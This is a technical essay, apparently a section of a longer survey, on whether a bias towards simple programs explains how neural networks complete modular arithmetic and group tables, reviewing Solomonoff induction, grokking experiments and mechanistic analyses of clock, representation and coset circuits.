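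Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that "the most complex hypotheses" is not a well-defined set, because a rule can have endlessly many, ever longer descriptions. There is a minimum length, however, so a learner can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until the true rule is included. They accept that a rule's length depends on the encoding, and argue that what a learner can learn efficiently depends on it too. But they agree with Herrmann that none of this makes a simple hypothesis more likely to be true.

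*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that respects both Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, criticises this standard by asking which machine it refers to. A string of zeros is simpler than ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one.

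Defenders answer that predictions based on any two universal machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. Neth grants this but points out that it gives no reason to predict green over grue after any finite number of emeralds. Convergence therefore doesn't help with a table whose hidden half is fixed.

Neth mainly argues that even convergence fails in practice. The universal prior can't be computed, so users must approximate it. But every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one that always contradicts its predictions. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and their users may then move towards complete disagreement while seeing the same data. So defenders can't appeal both to convergence to excuse the choice of machine and to approximation to excuse the lack of computability.

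Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let a sequence grow, the complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount, as they do with U and V. Sterkenburg also argues that "approximating Solomonoff induction" rules out no computable prediction method, because each one counts as an approximation for some universal machine and set of time limits. The practical advice is to ask directly what bias a method has and which data suit it. In an earlier paper, however, Sterkenburg draws a qualified justification of Occam's razor from statistical learning theory.

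Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly an agent can perform when its prior is based on a poorly chosen machine. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a universal prior under which departing from that behaviour probably brings zero reward forever. AIXI follows the behaviour as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a small threshold ε, so it never learns that departing would not have this result. The machine that defines this prior needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, or about 10 bits when ε is one thousandth.

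Leike and Hutter report that the choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where changing it alters the number of errors by at most a constant. The two cases differ because a sequence predictor sees every outcome, while AIXI never sees what would have followed from the actions it avoids. A learner with a half-hidden table is closer to AIXI's position. Adding exploration alleviates AIXI's problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, and the equivalent for a table would be to ask for some of the hidden cells.

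### Would a natural language settle it?

V and W are contrived, so one could reply that the constant is small between languages people would actually use. Leike and Hutter discuss a rule that would make this precise by accepting a machine only if a short compiler lets a reference machine run its programs, and perhaps only if the reverse also holds. V fails this test because its compiler contains a 41,000-bit table. Leike and Hutter object that the rule merely moves the choice to the reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid choosing a reference machine by rating each machine according to how easily the others simulate it. The attempt failed because the ratings would have had to settle into a stable distribution, and none exists.

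Even if we accept some ordinary language as the reference, the constant has to be small compared with the table. By the last section's direct count, a 705-bit rule that fits a random visible half can be wrong in at most about 15 per cent of the hidden half. If switching to another machine, also fixed in advance, can lengthen a rule by up to 1,000 bits, the shortest fitting rule may take 1,705 bits, and the limit rises to 36 per cent. With a constant of 4,000 bits, there is no guarantee.

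A much smaller difference between machines can reverse the order of two rules that are close in length. Addition with one altered hidden cell is only about 20 bits longer than plain addition, so a difference of a few dozen bits can change which value is simplest for that cell. In the five-letter puzzle, the whole list takes 58 bits, so almost any realistic constant is too large for the reply to hold. The reply therefore works against a completion with a random hidden half, which is 40,000 bits longer than addition, but it doesn't settle the order of rules that are nearly as short as addition.

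### Do data and networks share a language?

Goldblum and colleagues reply with experiments, measuring complexity in a fixed language and arguing that real data and neural networks both lean towards what is simple in that language. For number sequences, they devised small languages in which they could calculate complexity directly. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to the less complex sequences, and untrained models of the same type, with random parameters, also favoured simple continuations. They also rearranged data on advertising clicks and flight delays as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These networks favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the data had no spatial structure.

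They also use trained networks as evidence that the data are simple. The network serves as the hypothesis in a two-part description of the labels, whose length is roughly that of the compressed network plus its total loss in bits. For most of the datasets they tried, this description was much shorter than a list of the labels. This would be hard to achieve for an operation table. Listing the modulo-97 table takes only 62,100 bits, while the network of Power and colleagues has about 400,000 parameters. Someone would have to compress the network to about 0.15 bits per parameter before the description became shorter than the list.

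Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why. An appeal to the past success of simple rules runs into the counting argument again, this time for sequences of problems. This objection to simplicity as advice seems right to the extent that the advice rests on a track record. It is much weaker against simplicity as a description of networks. If networks favour what is short in ordinary languages, and experimenters pick operations that are short in those languages, then the networks will tend to complete the tables, whether or not anyone can justify the preference. Experiments on tables can test whether networks do favour such operations, but click data can't.

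### From simplicity to accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues would give up on absolute simplicity and prefer what is accessible from the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*, which one can specify by writing it out in full, sending a compressed file, giving a command that downloads it, or naming it to someone who owns a copy. In the modulo-19 example, f₁ is accessible after a single observation. No accessible method would single out f₂ before all three observations have been made, because a method that did so would have to contain equivalent information from the start.

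To make this exact, they give the universal computer U a second tape, q, which holds everything the learner has, such as software, books or a copy of the web. M^q(x) is the probability that U, with access to q and random bits as its program, prints something that begins with x. For a table, x would be the list of answers in some fixed order. Let μ_p be any other predictor, with code p, and let L be the total loss over x. Their Theorem 3 is

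L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) ≤ MI^q(p : x),

where each inequality holds up to a constant that depends only on U. The term MI^q(p : x) is log₂ of M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x), the number of bits that access to p saves in describing x for someone who already has q. In words, another predictor can beat M^q only by as much as its code contains information about the data that q lacks.

The proof uses the fact that U, with p on its second tape, can simulate μ_p using a fixed-length program, so μ_p(x) is at most a constant times M^p(x). The difference in loss, log₂ of μ_p(x) / M^q(x), is therefore at most log₂ of M^p(x) / M^q(x) plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing the last ratio by M^(p,q)(x) splits its logarithm into the two MI terms. The second inequality holds because extra information never makes a description more than a constant longer, so the subtracted term is never below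 zero by more than a constant.

Another of their theorems shows that a program of r bits can't, on average, generate a p that has more than about r bits of new information about x. A short program therefore can't be expected to produce a rival p with much more information about x.

For the modulo-97 table, a predictor with the correct key built in could beat M^q by about 500 bits, because q contains no information about which symbol stands for which number. A predictor with only addition modulo 97 built in would gain almost nothing over M^q if q includes a programming language and an algebra textbook.

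The guarantee is that no realistic alternative does much better than M^q. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that M^q will fill in a table correctly. On a random table, M^q and the alternatives all fail. The guarantee also concerns the total loss when the learner sees each answer before predicting the next, so it doesn't protect against a machine like V when the learner never sees half the answers.

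The dependence on language remains. If q contains the rival table in a prominent place, M^q favours the rival, and from the vantage point of people raised on "grue", grue is the accessible hypothesis. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, since a learner doesn't choose its vantage point. Their answer resembles Goodman's entrenchment, with stored information in place of habits of speech. The theorem also doesn't establish anything about trained networks. M^q is incomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias in a network's parameters extends to short programs in general.

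### Tables without names

Operation tables have an advantage over the emeralds in Goodman's grue problem because their symbols are arbitrary. A learner that starts with no preference among the symbols must therefore treat two tables alike whenever renaming the symbols turns one into the other.

Multiplication modulo 97 without zero has the same table as addition modulo 96, once the elements are renamed. The same is true of multiplication modulo p without zero and addition modulo p − 1 for every prime p, because every prime has a primitive root, a number whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders modulo p. Since 5 is a primitive root of 97, renaming each 5^i as i turns the first table into the second. People who calculate with digits find multiplication harder, but a learner that never sees digits can't detect the difference.

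Power and colleagues point out that, apart from a row of zeros, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the elements renamed. Their networks needed about the same amount of data for division as for subtraction, both modulo 97. Those two tables have very similar patterns, but they are not exact renamings of each other.

Making a rigged machine ignore the symbols' names also weakens its bias. V stores the modulo-97 rival under one particular naming. If we average V's prior over all 97! namings, the rival needs a 505-bit key, just as addition does, and its lead over addition shrinks from about 700 bits to a little under 200. The remaining lead is roughly the length of the addition program without its key, and is still more than enough for the rival to win the vote.

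In the five-letter puzzle, too, no renaming turns the rival into addition. In the rival, the four cells where rows d and m meet columns k and r contain only m and r, each twice. Addition modulo 5 has no such block, whatever names its elements are given. A learner that ignores names can therefore distinguish the two patterns, but ignoring names gives it no reason to prefer the one that is a group.

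A network's design determines how much the names of the rows, columns and results affect its learning. Mathematicians call two tables isotopic if separate renamings of the rows, columns and results turn one into the other. Subtraction is isotopic to addition because x − y is x + (−y), so renaming each column y as −y turns one table into the other. A learner unaffected by all three sets of names would find the two equally easy. The transformers of Power and colleagues use the same tokens for rows and columns, and they tended to need less data for symmetric operations such as x + y than for closely related asymmetric ones such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspect that the architecture is partly responsible, since a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring the order of its inputs. If so, the architecture acts as a reference machine on which symmetric operations have shorter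 programs.

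## Does program length predict which tables networks complete?

If networks favour operations with short programs, operations with programs of similar length should be about equally hard for them. Arithmetic modulo 97 allows a direct test because two formulas of almost the same length can define very different tables.

### What each operation needed

Power and colleagues trained networks on many different fractions of each operation's table and plotted the best accuracy reached on the hidden cells within 100,000 steps. Networks tended to need more of the table for operations that look more complicated. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) report results for 35 operations modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers for up to 300,000 steps, with three random starting points, and raised the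 training fraction from 30 to 90 per cent in ten-point increments.

The first seven operations below come from Power and colleagues' list, and the other five are for comparison. The middle column shows how many additions, subtractions and multiplications each formula takes, counted by hand.

| Operation modulo 97 | Arithmetic steps | Smallest training fraction that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 30% |
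| x − y | 1 | 30% |
| x² + y² | 3 | 30% |
| x² + xy + y² | 4 | 80% |
| x³ + xy | 3 | 90% |
| x² + xy + y² + x | 5 | none (67% accuracy at 90%) |
| x³ + xy² + y | 5 | none (18% accuracy at 90%) |
| 2x + y | 2 | 50% |
| (x + y)² | 2 | 30% |
| (x + y)³ | 3 | 30% |
| (x + y)⁷ | 5 | 30% |
| x⁷ + y⁷ | 9 | 30% |

The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Three steps are enough to compute x² + y², (x + y)³ or x³ + xy, but the networks needed 30 per cent of the table for the first two and 90 per cent for x³ + xy. The longest calculation listed, x⁷ + y⁷, is among the easiest to learn. (x + y)², which expands to x² + 2xy + y², differs from x² + xy + y² in a single coefficient, but the networks needed 30 per cent of the table for the first and 80 per cent for the second.

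The hardest case is x³ + xy² + y, which the networks of Power and colleagues only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the table visible. Its formula has four more steps than addition. Choosing the operation and two inputs for each step takes about 6 bits, so the whole description grows from about 705 bits to less than 735. A learner that preferred the shortest description would switch from listing the visible cells to using the rule after about 111 cells instead of 107. It would need only four or five more cells than for addition, but the networks failed even with thousands more.

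The modulus also affects whether networks generalise. Furuta and colleagues found that networks generalised on x³ + xy modulo 97 but not modulo 59 or 113, although the programs for the three tables differ only in that number.

Program length separates all 35 of these tables from random ones. Each has a description of roughly 700 bits, while a random table needs about 62,100 and gives a network nothing to generalise from. A short program therefore seems necessary for a network to complete a table, but it isn't sufficient, and among tables with short programs, length predicts difficulty poorly.

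### Why did networks fail on x³ + xy² + y?

The network may fail because it cannot represent the table, because training favours another completion, or because training does not find the formula in the time available.

Lack of capacity is the least likely explanation. Power and colleagues' networks stored 95 per cent of the cells, so the other 5 per cent would probably have fitted too. Networks can also calculate such polynomials instead of storing them. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) set a network's weights by hand so that one part computes each term and a final part adds the terms. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on all six of their test cases, which were three-term polynomials that they report ordinary training does not learn. At the widths they used, however, such a network has about 1.2 million weights for arithmetic modulo 97, three times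 as many as Power and colleagues' transformer. A network the size of that transformer might have room to store the cells but not to do this particular calculation.

A preference for short programs would be very unlikely to lead a network away from the formula, because listing 95 per cent of the table takes about 59,000 bits. The list would be the shorter description only if the network's own "language" added more than 58,000 bits to the formula. A preference for something else, such as small weights, could still disfavour the formula.

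For some easier operations, the failure seems to come from the search. When Furuta and colleagues trained networks on 2x + y from a random start, with 30 per cent of the table visible, the networks got only 3.1 per cent of the hidden cells right. A new network generalised at the same training fraction when they gave it the number representations of a network that had learned addition and kept them fixed. A transformer trained on multiplication likewise helped with xy + y. A network of this size can therefore complete both tables from 30 per cent of their cells, but the random start prevented it from doing so.

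Training on several operations at once can also help a network learn a harder one. Furuta and colleagues found that x² + xy + y² became easier when the network also learned x² + y² and (x + y)². This makes algebraic sense because the harder expression is half the sum of the two easier ones.

Neither method worked for x³ + xy² + y. Using parts from networks trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication did not lead to generalisation, whatever fraction of the table was visible. Joint training with (x + y)³ raised accuracy, but it levelled off below 100 per cent. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, also trained a simpler two-layer network on the operation, and its accuracy never rose above 1 per cent, even with 90 per cent of the table visible.

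The 18 per cent accuracy that Furuta and colleagues' transformers reached is well above chance, but it does not necessarily mean that they had begun to learn the formula. In the row for any nonzero x, the columns y and −1/x − y hold the same answer, so every answer in that row except one occurs twice. A learner that used only this pattern could fill a hidden cell by guessing among the answers visible just once in its row. With 90 per cent of the cells visible, it would be right about 9 per cent of the time.

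It is still unclear whether training disfavours this formula or would eventually reach it. Runs limited to 300,000 steps can't show which, because division without weight decay took about a million.

### How much data do networks need?

Even on the easiest operations, networks use far more data than the 1 per cent of the table at which the code-length calculation breaks even. The lowest fraction in Furuta and colleagues' experiments was 30 per cent.

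In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation. Early in training, their networks behave much like a kernel method, which predicts a new cell from its similarity to each visible cell, using a similarity measure chosen before training. With n visible cells, its predictions are combinations of n fixed functions. If the method also treats all symbols alike, it must work equally well for every renaming of the addition table, and combinations of a few functions can't fit all the renamings well. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a method can't predict well unless it sees at least some constant fraction of the table, however large the modulus.

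Later in training, the network's measure of similarity changes and this limit no longer applies. For modulus p, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a two-layer network generalises from about p^(5/3) of the p² cells if it fits those cells well while its largest weight stays small. For p = 97, p^(5/3) is about 2,050 cells, or 22 per cent of the table, but this is only a rough guide because the result ignores constant and logarithmic factors. Their experiments support the same rate of growth.

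The number of cells the ideal learner needs grows more slowly. Most of its description is the key, which takes log₂ p! bits, and each visible cell supplies log₂ p bits, so it needs roughly p cells. The kernel method needs a number proportional to p², and the later network needs one proportional to p^(5/3). Growth of p^(5/3) also fits Gromov's observation that the required fraction of the table falls as the modulus rises.

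The fraction of the table a network needs to see depends on the training method and the type of network as well as the operation. Gromov's networks generalised with plain gradient descent, but better optimisers and regularisation reduced the amount of data needed. Gromov expects that choosing the visible cells deliberately instead of at random would reduce it further. Gromov's two-layer networks needed more than 95 per cent of the table for perfect accuracy on x² + xy + y², while Furuta and colleagues' transformers needed 80 per cent.

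### Trading data for training time

Training time can make up for some missing data. Power and colleagues measured this on S₅, the group of rearrangements of five objects, training for up to 500,000 steps with seven runs for each training fraction. When the training set was between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to reach 99 per cent accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent multiplies that time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell as the training set shrank.

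The S₅ table has 120² = 14,400 cells. A key for its 120 symbols takes about 660 bits, so if the program takes 200 bits, as it does for addition, the key and program together take about 860 bits. Listing a cell takes 6.9 bits, so the rule becomes shorter than a list after about 125 cells. That is 0.9 per cent of the table, slightly less than one percentage point, which is 144 cells.

With 25 per cent of the table visible, the network still has almost 30 times as many cells as the break-even number. These cells contain plenty of information about the rule, so the extra training time must go into finding it. Solomonoff induction and MDL don't account for search time, so they can't predict this trade-off between visible cells and training time. The 100,000-step limit therefore also affects the ranking of operations. An operation that appears to need 50 per cent of the table may need less with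 longer training.

### Symmetry, degree and Fourier patterns

Symmetry in the two operands helps to explain why similar formulas need different amounts of data. Power and colleagues found that x² + xy + y² tended to need less data than x² + xy + y² + x, which is not symmetric. Furuta and colleagues' networks needed 30 per cent of the table for the symmetric xy + x + y and 50 per cent for xy + y.

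Renaming explains this last pair. Since xy + x + y = (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, adding 1 to every number turns the table for xy + x + y into the multiplication table, and both tables needed 30 per cent. But xy + y = (x + 1)y is only isotopic to multiplication, because matching the tables requires renaming the row symbols but not the column symbols. That difference matters for a transformer that uses the same tokens for rows and columns. The same holds for 2x + y and addition.

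Across a wider range of operations, symmetry does not predict how much of the table a network needs. Networks needed 80 per cent of the table for x² + xy + y² and 70 per cent for (x − y)⁴, which are both symmetric, but only 30 per cent for x³ + 2y, which is not. The degree of the polynomial does not predict it either, since the seventh powers were easier than x² + xy + y².

Furuta and colleagues also used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. The network's weights showed recognisable wave patterns for operations on which it generalised, but not for those on which it failed. Because this analysis requires a trained network, it can't be used to predict which operations a network will learn. Gromov suggested using the required training fraction as a measure of complexity, but this also has limited use because it restates the ranking without explaining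 it.

### Sums in disguise

The best predictor for the polynomials is whether the operation is a sum in disguise. Doshi and colleagues propose that networks learn modular polynomials of the form

h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) modulo p,

where g₁, g₂ and h are any functions of one number. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has this form, because it adds exponents, and the zeros are a minor exception. Gromov had earlier worked out weights that solve many operations of this kind.

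Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by adding or subtracting one term in polynomials of this form. They trained two-layer networks on half of each table. Accuracy on the hidden cells was 100 per cent for (4x + y²)³ modulo 97 but 2.27 per cent after they added xy. It was also 100 per cent for (2x + 3y)⁴, and 3.93 per cent after they subtracted x². Subtracting y from (5x³ + 2y⁴)² gave a less clear result, because accuracy was still 72 per cent, though it was less than 3 per cent for the same polynomial modulo 23.

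The rule also fits the transformer results of Furuta and colleagues, dividing their 35 operations into two groups that program length does not separate. The transformers generalised on all 31 operations of the required form with 70 per cent of the table or less, and on 22 of these with 30 per cent. They did not generalise on any of the other four (x² + xy + y², x³ + xy, x² + xy + y² + x and x³ + xy² + y) with less than 80 per cent.

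However, being a product of simple factors is not enough. Modulo 97, x² + xy + y² equals (x − 35y)(x − 61y), although Furuta and colleagues call it non-factorisable. Each factor contains both x and y, so taking exponents doesn't separate the operands as it does for xy.

The rule has exceptions, however. Power and colleagues' networks learned the mixed operation, which divides for odd y and subtracts for even y. If a table is a sum in disguise and every column contains each symbol once, the changes that turn one column into another can be made in any order with the same result. Subtraction and division give different results in different orders, so the mixed operation can't be a sum in disguise. S₅ can't be one either, because order matters there too, yet networks complete its table from less than a third of the cells.

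### Tensor rank and words in groups

Tensor rank covers both addition tables with relabelled elements and groups such as S₅. We can write a table as a cube with a 1 at position (a, b, c) whenever a∘b = c, and 0s elsewhere. In a simple cube, each entry is the product of a number for its row, a number for its column and a number for its result. The table's rank is the smallest number of simple cubes that add up to its cube.

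*Learning Words in Groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) shows that a closely related type of network, in which each hidden unit multiplies two sums, can represent a table if and only if the table's rank is at most the number of hidden units. The paper's formulas imply that addition modulo 97 has a rank of at most 145, compared with a general upper limit of 9,409. Merging or renaming rows, columns or results never raises the rank, so the limit of 145 also applies to every polynomial whose table can be made from the addition table in this way. But rank can't explain why 2x + y needed more data than x + y, because renaming only the values of x turns one table into the other without changing the rank.

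Shutman and colleagues studied "words" in groups. A word is a string such as aba⁻¹, which means the product of a, b and the inverse of a, in that order. They report that an ordinary two-layer network can learn any word in any finite group if it is wide enough. They compared short words with an 11-letter one, aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹, in three groups.

| Group | Number of elements | Limit on rank, a²b | Limit on rank, 11-letter word | General limit |
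|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₈ (symmetries of an octagon) | 16 | 52 | 40 | 256 |
| M₅(2) | 32 | 152 | 48 | 1,024 |
| S₄ (rearrangements of four objects) | 24 | 342 | 446 | 576 |

In D₈ and M₅(2), the longer word has the lower limit. In M₅(2), with half the table visible, networks with the same width and hidden-unit type reached a median accuracy of 99.6 per cent on the 11-letter word. For the three-letter word aba, whose limit on rank is also 152, the reported run used 70 per cent of the table and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Shutman and colleagues did not search for the smallest fraction that would work, so these runs don't prove that the longer word needs less data.

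The long word in M₅(2) simplifies to a³b⁴. In this group, swapping two elements either leaves their product unchanged or multiplies it by one fixed element, which cancels itself when it appears twice. Moving every a in the word to the front makes these extra factors cancel. Because b⁴ takes only four values in this group, the table's 32 columns are of only four kinds, and a learner can fill many hidden cells by copying from matching columns. The number of letters therefore overstates the word's program length. Even so, a³b⁴ is longer than aba, and rank directly reflects the repeated columns.

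### Changing one number in the formula

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, nearly hold the length of the formula constant. Their 49 symbols stand for pairs of numbers modulo 7. Eight numbers from 0 to 6 define each multiplication rule, so there are 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible rules. Specifying one takes at most 22.5 bits beyond the program and key that every rule needs.

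One of these rules is multiplication of complex numbers, in which i² = −1. Notsawo and colleagues found that changing just one of the eight numbers, for example to make i² = 1, could greatly shorten or lengthen the delay between memorising and generalising.

Notsawo and colleagues also sorted the rules by whether they were associative, were commutative and had an identity element, and sampled ten from each class. Associative rules without an identity were the easiest, especially those that were also commutative, while the other classes did not differ clearly in difficulty. The role of the identity is doubtful, though, because they probably put some rules with an identity in the wrong class. They count 996 rules with all three properties, but rewriting complex multiplication in terms of different pairs of basic elements already gives 1,008. The effect of changing a single number doesn't depend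 on this classification.

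## What do networks that complete a table compute?

Formula length may predict difficulty poorly because networks do not calculate by following the formulas. Researchers who examined the weights of networks that had completed the addition table found that the networks represent numbers as angles.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network generalised after about 10,000 steps, and they worked out from its weights how it computed the sums.

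The method is easier to follow modulo 5. The numbers 0 to 4 sit at equal steps of 72° around a circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. A full turn is five steps, so dropping it leaves the remainder after division by 5, and 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5 (d∘m = w in the five-letter puzzle).

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

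cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

| | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| 3, at 216° | −0.809 | −0.588 |
| 4, at 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |
| 3 + 4, from the identities | −0.809 | 0.588 |

The last row is the position of 2. The network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. It does this at several frequencies and adds the scores. At frequency 2, for example, each step around the circle is 144° instead of 72°.

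| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while wrong answers score high at some and low at others. This difference matters more for larger tables. The modulo-113 network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as high as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

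Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Five cosines, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in its scores, and replacing the scores with those cosines reduced the loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else cut it by 70 per cent. The network therefore relies on the rotations, and the rest of its output is slightly harmful noise.

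### Variations on the circle

Other networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this circuit, known as the "pizza", with the angle-adding circuit, known as the "clock". Both can occur in the same network.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both follow one template, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use this way. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that belongs to all the groups.

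The circle also appears in a network that generates images. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model trained on a picture version of modular addition and finds periodic features that combine through the same trigonometric identities.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that multiply also use only a few frequencies when the numbers are placed around the circle by exponent. Multiplication had looked like an exception because earlier analyses found a mixture of all frequencies, which the paper traces to the order they used. Modulo 5, the order by exponent is 1, 2, 4, 3 (the successive powers of 2), and each step is a quarter turn. To multiply 3 by 4, the network adds 270° and 180° and gets 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 2. The circuit is as simple as the one for addition, but only when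 it is described in terms of exponents.

### A matrix for each symbol

Rotations on one circle can't reproduce S₅ (rearrangements of five objects), because rotations give the same result in either order. Matrices can reproduce it, because the order in which they are multiplied can matter. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each symbol so that the matrix for a times the matrix for b is the matrix for a∘b, the table's entry for a and b.

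Rearrangements of three objects, A, B and C, are a small example. In each row of the matrix, the position of the 1 shows which object ends up in the place that row represents.

| Rearrangement | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: swap the first two places | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | BAC |
| Q: swap the last two places | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 | ACB |
| QP: first P, then Q | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | BCA |
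| PQ: first Q, then P | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | CAB |

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses such matrices for any finite group. It looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For every candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal to get the trace. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the example, the trace counts the positions where two arrangements agree, so it is 3 when BCA is compared with itself and 1 when BCA is compared with BAC.

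Modular addition is a special case. Its matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. This trace is twice the score in the addition circuit.

A representation that can't be split into smaller ones is called irreducible. S₅ has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which gives every element the number 1. The smallest of the six is the sign, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign can't identify an answer on its own, because 60 of the 120 rearrangements share each value, but the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, can. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the traces from these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores.

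### Do networks really multiply matrices?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on S₅ and disagreed. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the network looks up or multiplies representation matrices. They argue that its hidden units respond to cosets. A coset is a subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) or a shifted copy of one, such as all the rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

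One type of unit adds two numbers to test whether two rearrangements, done one after the other, combine into a member of this coset. They do if the first moves the object from place 5 to some place z and the second moves it from z to place 1.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
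| Number if the second rearrangement moves an object from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is 0 exactly when both numbers come from the same column, which means the object ends up in place 1. A hidden unit replaces negative sums with 0, so it outputs 0 for both a match and a negative sum. A second unit with all signs reversed separates the two cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, identify the whole rearrangement.

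More than 99 per cent of hidden units showed some concentration on cosets across 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆ (rearrangements of six objects). Stander and colleagues also altered the S₅ networks to test their account. Reversing the signs of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to 0, but reversing the signs of both inputs' numbers left it at 100 per cent, as the account predicts. The loss fell when they made each unit output the absolute value of its sum. This makes sense if the units test for zero, because one unit can then detect both positive and negative sums, which would otherwise take two.

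The two accounts are hard to distinguish by their scores alone, because the number of cosets that the product and a candidate share rises and falls with the trace. In the three-object example, both methods count the places where the arrangements agree.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the accounts. For the standard representation of S₅, the structure is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the representation's matrices rearrange. Each hidden unit uses a pair of these vectors, so the network does contain the representation, as Chughtai and colleagues held. Each vector can move to only five positions, so the units' inputs take only a few distinct values, which explains the cosets.

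Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove how accurate the networks are. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the real network can depart from it, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be weak. For S₅, the program runs three times as fast as checking every cell, and it guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55 per cent, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the method of calculating the guarantee may be too crude.

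### What training provably finds

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training leads to this kind of structure for any finite group. The proof covers a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs, trained from random weights by an idealised form of gradient descent. With probability one, each hidden unit ends up using a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if the representation is complex).

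For commutative groups, they also show that the representation strongest in a unit at the start almost surely survives, while the others shrink exponentially fast. Every non-trivial representation is equally likely to survive, so which one a unit ends up with depends on its random starting weights and not on any ranking by simplicity.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies products of k elements instead of two. It proves that a two-layer network with extremely small starting weights learns one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the symbols. The usual encoding gives each symbol its own input, so for a commutative group it contains all non-trivial representations at equal strength and favours none of them.

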